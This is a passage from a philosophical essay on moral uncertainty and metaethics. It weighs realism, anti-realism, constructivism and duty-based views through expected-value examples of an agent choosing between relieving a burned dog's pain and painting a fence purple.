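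The agent may also lose control of what it has saved. The forum post *The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed* raises this objection to the argument that humanity should avoid extinction now because it can always decide to stop existing later. In the worst futures, the post argues, the people or machines in charge will be unable or unwilling to stop. It quotes Lukas Gloor, who says that if careful altruists control the future, they will already have averted most of the bad outcomes. One commenter adds that the argument works best when the options you keep open are your own. If machines that want to fill the universe with paperclips first stopped to consider whether to make them green or blue, the delay would do little to reassure anyone else.

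This is a serious objection for people who already think that suffering is bad. It is weaker against an agent with a symmetric prior, which can't say whether a cruel successor would do harm. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that the agent's savings will fall into the hands of someone with a fixed aim, such as causing pain or painting fences. That person is as likely to do good as harm, so the savings would then have an expected value of zero, and the value of waiting falls from 0.2 to 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14. Waiting would be worse than acting at random only if the successor were more than 50 per cent likely to respond to the evidence by promoting the opposite of what it supports, and few people would do that. But many might use the savings before any evidence arrived, and if this were certain, waiting would be no better than acting at random.

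Preserving options may also be too narrow an aim. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) argues against Bostrom's principle that impartial altruists should make reducing existential risk their sole priority, on the grounds that many other actions could also substantially affect the long-term future. An agent with no evidence about value can't tell whether most of those effects would be good, but it has reason to favour actions that would make later decision-makers more ready to inquire and act on what they find.

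### The price of waiting

Waiting can use up time the agent could have spent doing good. In a third example from *Moral Uncertainty*, a student, Sophie, must choose between becoming a lawyer, which would help her family, and working for a charity abroad. She is 95 per cent confident that helping her family is a hundred times more important than helping strangers, and 5 per cent confident that the two matter equally. If she could find out for certain which view is right by studying ethics, she should be willing to spend up to 16 years of a 40-year career on it. If she studied for longer, she would lose more good work than the answer was worth.

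Sophie loses something by waiting because she already has opinions about what is good. For an agent that is 55 per cent confident that relief is good, relief now is worth 0.1. If the agent first waits for the signal that is right 60 per cent of the time, it can expect 0.2. But if half its resources disappear while it waits, it can expect only 0.1, so it gains nothing by waiting. If more than half disappear, it should have acted at once.

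For an agent whose acts all tie, resources spent today are worth 0 in expectation, so by its own estimate it loses no value in giving them up. If it faced a 1 per cent chance of losing everything each year, it would have about a 37 per cent chance of still having its savings after a century, and a signal at that point would be worth 0.37 × 0.2 ≈ 0.07. By the same reasoning, it can spend nearly its whole budget on inquiry, provided it keeps enough to act on what it finds. It also has to stop inquiring at some point, because an agent that always waits for slightly better evidence never acts on the evidence it has.

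Bostrom thinks humanity can be patient, because the resources a spacefaring civilisation could reach would last so long that a delay of several million years counts as "brief". But he doesn't think it is safe to stand still. Someone may discover an easy way to cause enormous destruction, and in a large enough population somebody will use it. He compares humanity to a rocket in mid-air, which could save fuel by hovering but would eventually crash. Keeping one's options open may therefore require a good deal of action. Someone with no evidence about value can still work out which actions are needed, because that depends on facts about spaceflight and weapons.

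### Is it better not to find out about nihilism?

An inquirer might learn that nothing matters. *Moral nihilism*, a narrower view, denies that anything is morally right or wrong but allows for facts about what it is rational to do. Elliott and Isserow (2021) argue in *Don't Stop Believing (Hold onto That Warm Fuzzy Feeling)* that most people would do better not to look into whether moral nihilism is true.

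Elliott and Isserow imagine Alice, who is deciding whether to help her friend Bob carry a sofa upstairs. She gives moral nihilism a probability of 10 per cent, and an infallible oracle offers to tell her, free of charge, whether it is true. Elliott and Isserow claim that she would usually want to do what she thinks is right even if nihilism were true, because she likes Bob and cares what people think of her. They also claim that she gets a warm feeling from believing she has done the right thing, that she would lose this feeling if she became a nihilist, and that nothing she gained by learning the truth would make up for the loss.

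Suppose helping is worth 10 to Alice if morality is real. If nihilism is true, helping is worth 6 while she still believes in morality and 5 once she doesn't. She will help Bob in every case, so the oracle's answer can't improve her decision, and it might make her feel worse. If she turns the oracle down, she can expect 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 6 = 9.6. If she accepts, she can expect 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 5 = 9.5. Elliott and Isserow make exceptions for philosophers, who may enjoy the question or want to publish on it, and for people with crippling moral guilt.

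The claim about the warm feeling is the hardest to establish. Elliott and Isserow support it with the finding that people overrate their own morality more than their intelligence. They say this is because it is hard to check whether someone is a good person, which suggests that people want to be good as such, not merely helpful or honest.

Williams (2023) replies in *Moral Nihilism*, published in the journal *Ethics*, that later experiments favoured a different explanation, which is that people find being moral more desirable than being clever. Alice's good feelings may come from caring about particular things, such as helping Bob, which a nihilist can still care about. Williams also cites a study in which people felt best when they gave money to one needy child, and less good with each additional child they helped. They can hardly have thought that helping more children was less right, so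 sympathy probably explains the feeling better than a sense of duty does.

This leaves Elliott and Isserow with a dilemma. The more they insist that Alice would keep caring about her friends, the less reason they have to think she would lose the warm feeling. If they say instead that she would stop caring, the oracle's answer might change what she does, and their argument that she has nothing to gain fails. Williams doesn't claim that Alice should accept the offer, and thinks that settling the question may take more evidence about how believing in nihilism affects people.

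Elliott and Isserow measure losses by what Alice wants, so their argument doesn't directly apply to an agent that wants only to promote what is valuable. If nothing is valuable, losing a warm feeling is no loss by that agent's standard. The danger for that agent is mistakenly concluding that nothing is valuable and giving up the search before the evidence arrives. Alice's oracle never makes mistakes, but an agent that has to rely on arguments could.

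## Does the problem disappear if value depends on what agents care about?

Inquiry helps the agent only if evidence about value exists. Anti-realists think the agent with the purple paint already has this evidence, because it knows what it and everyone else cares about.

Suppose the agent examines itself and finds that it wants the burned dog's pain to stop and doesn't care what colour the fence is. A realist who accepts premise 2 would say the agent was equally likely to find this whether relief is good or bad. If anti-realism is correct, the finding settles that, at least for this agent, relief is worth something and painting the fence purple isn't. The direction problem doesn't arise either, because minding suffering includes wanting less of it.

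### Street's constructivism

Street calls her version of this view constructivism. Guardo quotes her definition in *Constructivism, Intersubjectivity, Provability, and Triviality*. Roughly, a fact is a reason for someone to do something if, and because, the judgement that it is a reason withstands scrutiny from the standpoint of that person's other judgements about reasons.

Suppose a father thinks his son's bad marks are a reason to shout at him, and also thinks he has reason to help the boy learn. If shouting only makes his son too anxious to study, the father is wrong by his own standards about having a reason to shout, even if no facts about value exist apart from what he cares about.

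Constructivism also avoids Street's dilemma about evolution. Natural selection shaped our values, but on this view it would be no coincidence if they were roughly right, because what is right for us depends on what we value. Carlsmith's robot Rosie would have no envelope to worry about. If she still loved helium after scrutinizing that love, she would have reason to make it.

On this view, the dog's dislike of pain gives the agent a reason only if the agent cares about the dog, or about something that leads it to care. An anti-realist might instead say that whatever any creature minds is bad, and that everyone has reason to prevent it. Relief would then be better than paint even for an agent indifferent to dogs, since nearly every creature that can suffer minds suffering. But this principle would have to hold whether or not the agent cared about other creatures, and an agent without evidence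 about value could ask why it should accept it rather than its opposite. Street's more limited version avoids that question.

### Does anything still matter?

Parfit thought an answer like this gives up on value altogether. Skorupski (2018) says Parfit argued that either there are irreducible normative reasons or nothing matters. Schroeder reports in *What matters about metaethics?* that Parfit believed he and earlier moral philosophers such as Henry Sidgwick would have wasted much of their lives if normative truths turned out to be reducible to other truths.

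Brian Tomasik rejects the wager for moral realism in an essay on Reducing Suffering. The wager depends on the premise that nothing matters if realism is false, which most anti-realists deny. He compares it to arguing that we should assume divine revelation is real because nobody could know anything without it. That argument would only persuade someone who already thought revelation was the only source of knowledge. Tomasik says that if somebody published the moral truth in a book, he would read it out of interest and then go on doing what moved him most.

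He also doubts that people who say they care about objective morality really do. If it commanded them to eat live babies, he argues, anyone brought up in a world where this was common knowledge would probably regard objective morality as an evil to get rid of. This is a good test for someone whose devotion to objective morality is really devotion to kindness, but it won't persuade a realist who thinks morality couldn't command such a thing, or one who would reluctantly obey.

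An agent that can't decide between the two views can still get some guidance. Suppose it is 90 per cent confident in realism, has a symmetric prior about what would be valuable if realism is true, and gives the other 10 per cent to the view that value depends on its own concerns. It cares about suffering, so relief is worth +1 on that second view. The expected value of relief is then

0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 1 = +0.1.

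Tomasik warns that there is no definite rate for converting value on one theory into value on another. The rate makes no difference for an agent with a symmetric prior, because the realist part of its expected value is zero whatever the rate. Such an agent should therefore act on the chance that realism is false, which reverses the usual wager of acting as if realism is true.

A defender of the objection could add a mirror view, on which agents have reason to do the opposite of what they care about, but this view would be realist rather than anti-realist. Only some independent fact could make it worthwhile to frustrate one's own concerns, so the mirror view belongs with the realist hypotheses, which already cancel out. Enormous stakes are a more serious worry, as they were for the wagers, because they could let a tiny imbalance in the realist part of the prior outweigh the 0.1.

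### The envelope in the mountain

Carlsmith imagines another robot whose values depend on an envelope. This robot assumes that somebody buried a platinum chest in the middle of Mount Everest, and that an envelope inside the chest contains the correct ranking of possible worlds. Rosie knew that her envelope existed but didn't know what was written inside. The second robot studies geology, digs for years, and slowly realises that there is probably no envelope.

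If the envelope is missing, Carlsmith's bot doesn't fall back on its likes and dislikes, because it wasn't built to. It considers only what would be written in the envelope. It might break down, or it might ignore every possibility in which the envelope is missing and apply for funding to look for platinum chests in curled-up dimensions. Carlsmith thinks its devotion makes sense given how it works, but he doubts that all people work the same way, and he thinks he probably doesn't.

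To find out, he imagines learning for certain that there are no facts about value beyond the natural world. He and a friend then come across a deer with its leg caught in barbed wire. The deer is desperate to get free and they want to free it, so they do, then go home to bandage their hands. He never imagines being at a loss, or hoping that non-naturalism turns out to be true. He gets the same result when he imagines being among the last people alive, on a barren planet, with a choice between creating a joyful world and leaving only rocks.

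He admits that someone's imagined reactions are a fallible guide to what their mind is committed to, and that other people may react differently. A realist can also agree that we would free the deer and still ask whether we would have any reason to. So the story is better evidence about motivation than about value. But it suggests that the choice Parfit offers between irreducible reasons and nothing leaves out the way many people decide what to do.

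### People who only want the envelope

Some people seem to resemble the robot. Lukas Gloor calls their position *metaethical fanaticism*. They have made it their life's aim to do what is objectively right, in a sense that nobody can restate in other terms, and they would keep that aim however unlikely it became that anything is right in that sense. Gloor has talked to two people in the effective altruism movement who said they would bet their life's impact on it.

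Anti-realism, the view that value depends on what people care about, doesn't solve the problem for agents who care only about objective value. On this view, they have reason to pursue objective value. If they have no evidence about which things are objectively valuable, all their acts again rank equally.

The agent with the purple paint, which wants to promote whatever is valuable, may be in the same position. If it also wants the dog's pain to stop, the anti-realist can point to that desire as a guide to action. But if its only concern is to promote whatever is valuable regardless of what anyone cares about, it can't learn what to do with the paint even from perfect self-knowledge.

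Gloor wrote a dialogue to dissuade people from this position. Bob has built a superintelligent AI and asks it to do the most good, meaning what is truly good rather than what he would prefer on reflection. The AI replies that his request has no definite content. Pressed for a probability, it gives a 0.2 per cent chance that it is wrong about this in a way he would care about. Bob is delighted that the figure is so high and wants the AI to act on it. The AI warns him that it might end up spending most of the universe's resources on something like maximising entropy. Bob is tempted to insist that goodness must have something to do with the wellbeing of sentient creatures, but then realises that he would be substituting his own intuition for the objective truth.

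The story works because Bob's horror at the entropy shows that he cares about more than he admits. An agent with no other concerns would not be horrified. Gloor thinks people with no other concerns are rare. He expects that most people who say they want to do the most good would stop saying so if they became convinced that this meant collecting pebbles.

### Caligula and the purple painter

If value depends on what each agent cares about, someone who consistently cared only about purple would make no mistake by painting a fence purple while a dog burned beside it. Street accepts this and gives a much more extreme example, an ideally coherent Caligula whose only aim is to make other people suffer as much as possible. According to Guardo, this Caligula has conclusive reasons to torture people for fun.

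The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin considered this kind of result a decisive objection, because he thought torture is wrong whoever does it. *Objectivity and Truth* (2010), a blog post about Street's response to Dworkin, lists four replies she makes. She argues that hardly any real person has values as coherent as this Caligula's, and that if we imagined him in full detail, he would seem so strange that the verdict might no longer shock us. She also argues that we can still condemn him because we don't share his reasons, and that we would be entitled to stop him.

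The last two replies show that an anti-realist needn't tolerate Caligula, but they don't show that Caligula is wrong about what he has reason to do, which is the conclusion Dworkin wanted. Caligula can condemn us just as sincerely for interfering, and on Street's view neither side is mistaken about any fact about value.

Kantian constructivists think the purple painter is wrong by his own standards. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* (2011) sets out Korsgaard's argument. When we choose an aim, we treat it as valuable because we chose it, so we must also value our capacity to choose, which she calls our humanity. Consistency then requires us to value that capacity in everyone, so if she is right, even the purple painter has to respect other people.

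Critics answer that something can make other things valuable without being valuable itself. A detective may love solving murders, which she couldn't do if there were none, but she doesn't have to approve of murder. Caligula might also accept that his own humanity matters and see no inconsistency in ignoring everyone else's.

James Lenman, who raised the problem of cluelessness, thinks that Caligula's failure is political rather than a flaw in his reflection, since moral reasons come from people deliberating together. More recently, Street has looked for a problem that every agent faces. Anyone who cares about something can lose it, and she explores the idea that the best response is compassion, as Buddhists understand it. The purple painter faces this problem too, since his paint will fade, but it is hard to be sure that compassion would help him more than repainting would.

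### Agents with no concerns, and agents with unclear ones

If value depends on what agents care about, a mind with no goals, like the one the young Yudkowsky imagined, still has no reason to act. It has no judgements about reasons, so it has no standpoint from which any judgement could survive scrutiny. It has no reason to relieve suffering, to paint, or to acquire concerns that would give it reasons, so it makes no mistake by doing nothing.

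People have the opposite difficulty, since they have many concerns and don't know which would last. On a popular view called *idealising subjectivism*, you should value what an idealised version of you would value, for example one that knew all the facts. Carlsmith says in *On the limits of idealized values* that this has been roughly his best guess about metaethics, but that two problems bother him. One is circularity, because you seem to need some values already to pick out your ideal self. The other is indeterminacy, because there may be several candidates. Someone who spent a year nursing injured animals and then studied economics might end up with different values from someone who did these things in the other order. Carlsmith concludes that people can't forever try to approximate a self they would become, and must partly create it.

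Street's theory is supposed to explain how agents can be mistaken about their reasons without assuming anything substantive about what they ought to value. Greif (2025) raises five objections to it in *A Critique of Metaethical Constructivism*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a complaint from other critics that, when an agent's judgements conflict, Street's theory implausibly implies that there is no reason to choose any of the options.

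These problems are milder than having no evidence at all. Suppose a woman is 80 per cent confident that she would still mind animals' suffering after full reflection, and thinks she would otherwise be indifferent to it. If relieving the suffering has a value of 1 for her in the first case and 0 in the second, its expected value is 0.8. She can also improve her estimate by visiting a slaughterhouse or arguing with people who disagree with her, because her reactions are evidence of what she would care about.

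### Has the anti-realist changed the subject?

A realist will say that the anti-realist has answered a different question, telling the agent what it cares about when it asked what is valuable. Jacy Reese made a similar point in reply to Tomasik. He wrote that moral realism is by definition about what we *should* worry about, so not caring about it doesn't show that it doesn't matter.

Tomasik concedes that if "what matters" means what matters objectively, then nothing matters unless moral realism is true. But he thinks this definition is misleading, like defining free will as freedom from all prior causes and then announcing that nobody has it. He says most people who talk about what matters mean what matters to us. He adds that caring only about moral truth is itself a personal choice, just as caring about suffering is.

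The anti-realist can also ask why an objective fact about value should matter to us. Carlsmith describes a kind of realism on which people could understand everything about the universe, including that they ought to maximise helium, and still find nothing appealing about doing so. They might make the helium out of duty, but it would never seem worth making. Some realists accept this and, in that situation, would conclude that their motives were faulty and try to repair them.

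Dworkin might also use constructivism to argue for realism. He could judge that he has a reason not to torture, and that he would have it even if none of his other judgements supported it. If that judgement held up when he checked it against the rest of his views, constructivism would seem to imply that realism is true for him. Street replies that it could never hold up, because anyone can ask where their values came from, and anyone who does will face her evolutionary argument against realism.

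Guardo thinks Street's argument goes too far. It takes for granted certain standards of belief, such as preferring simpler scientific hypotheses, but Street holds that reasons for belief depend on the believer too. Guardo imagines Shannon, whose standards rule out drawing conclusions that would make her severely depressed. Concluding that she knew nothing about value would do that, so she can consistently remain a realist. Guardo doesn't think this matters much in practice, because actual realists aren't like Shannon.

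The objection assumes that value doesn't depend on what anyone wants, so the realist is right that someone who denies this is answering a different question. But if the objection's other premises are also true, nobody could ever act on an answer to the original question.

### Acting well without promoting value

Perhaps the agent should stop trying to work out what to promote. Premise 6 compares acts only by their expected value, but many philosophers think acting well partly means keeping promises, telling the truth and respecting other people, whatever the consequences. *On What Matters*, a review of Parfit's book in the London Review of Books, gives the example of a widow whose late husband led a secret life. A lie might spare her even greater misery, but it wrongs her if she wants the truth. It seems possible to know this without knowing whether happiness has intrinsic value.

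Whether an agent without evidence could know its duties depends on where duties come from. If duties are independent facts, as realists believe facts about value are, the agent faces the original difficulty again. It would have been just as convinced that lying is wrong even if lying had been a duty, so it should think a duty to lie is at least as likely as a duty to be honest.

Thomas Scanlon tries to derive duties from agreement. On his view, an act is wrong if it would violate principles that nobody could reasonably reject. To apply this test, the agent has to know what makes a rejection reasonable, for instance whether the pain a principle would cause is a good reason to reject it. Scanlon doesn't think agreement determines which reasons are good, so the agent would need evidence about that, which it doesn't have.

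Onora O'Neill, who is not the O'Neill of the normativity wager, assumes less. She argues that people who have to reason together can rely only on principles that the others could also follow. A group can't coherently adopt principles that would destroy its members' ability to act, which rules out harming, coercing and deceiving. This argument has no premise about value. It also favours one duty over its opposite, which simplicity couldn't do. If everyone had a duty to break promises, nobody would accept a promise and there would soon be none to break. A duty to keep promises doesn't have this problem.

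One can still ask why the agent should care whether others could follow its principles. Enoch raises this question against everyone who derives duties from the nature of agency. Someone might be content to be a "shmagent", who does something very like acting but ignores one of its rules. Defenders answer that only an agent could ask for a reason to be an agent, so anyone who asks is already bound by the rules. That may leave the questioner with no reply, but it is less clear that it gives anyone a reason to be honest. An agent that gives O'Neill's argument some chance of being sound, and finds no equally good argument for deceit, at least has some reason to tell the widow the truth.

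Rationality alone gives an agent little help in choosing between helping an injured dog and using a tin of purple paint. According to the encyclopedia, most Kantians deny that it yields a complete set of duties. An agent alone with the dog and the paint deceives and coerces nobody, whichever it chooses. If it had promised a neighbour a purple fence, its clearest duty would be to paint the fence rather than help the dog.

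Coherence is an easier goal for an agent that has no evidence about what is valuable. If the agent prefers relief to paint, paint to doing nothing, and doing nothing to relief, it can see that something is wrong with its preferences. But it can fix them by reversing any one of the three, and coherence doesn't favour the reversal that puts relief first.
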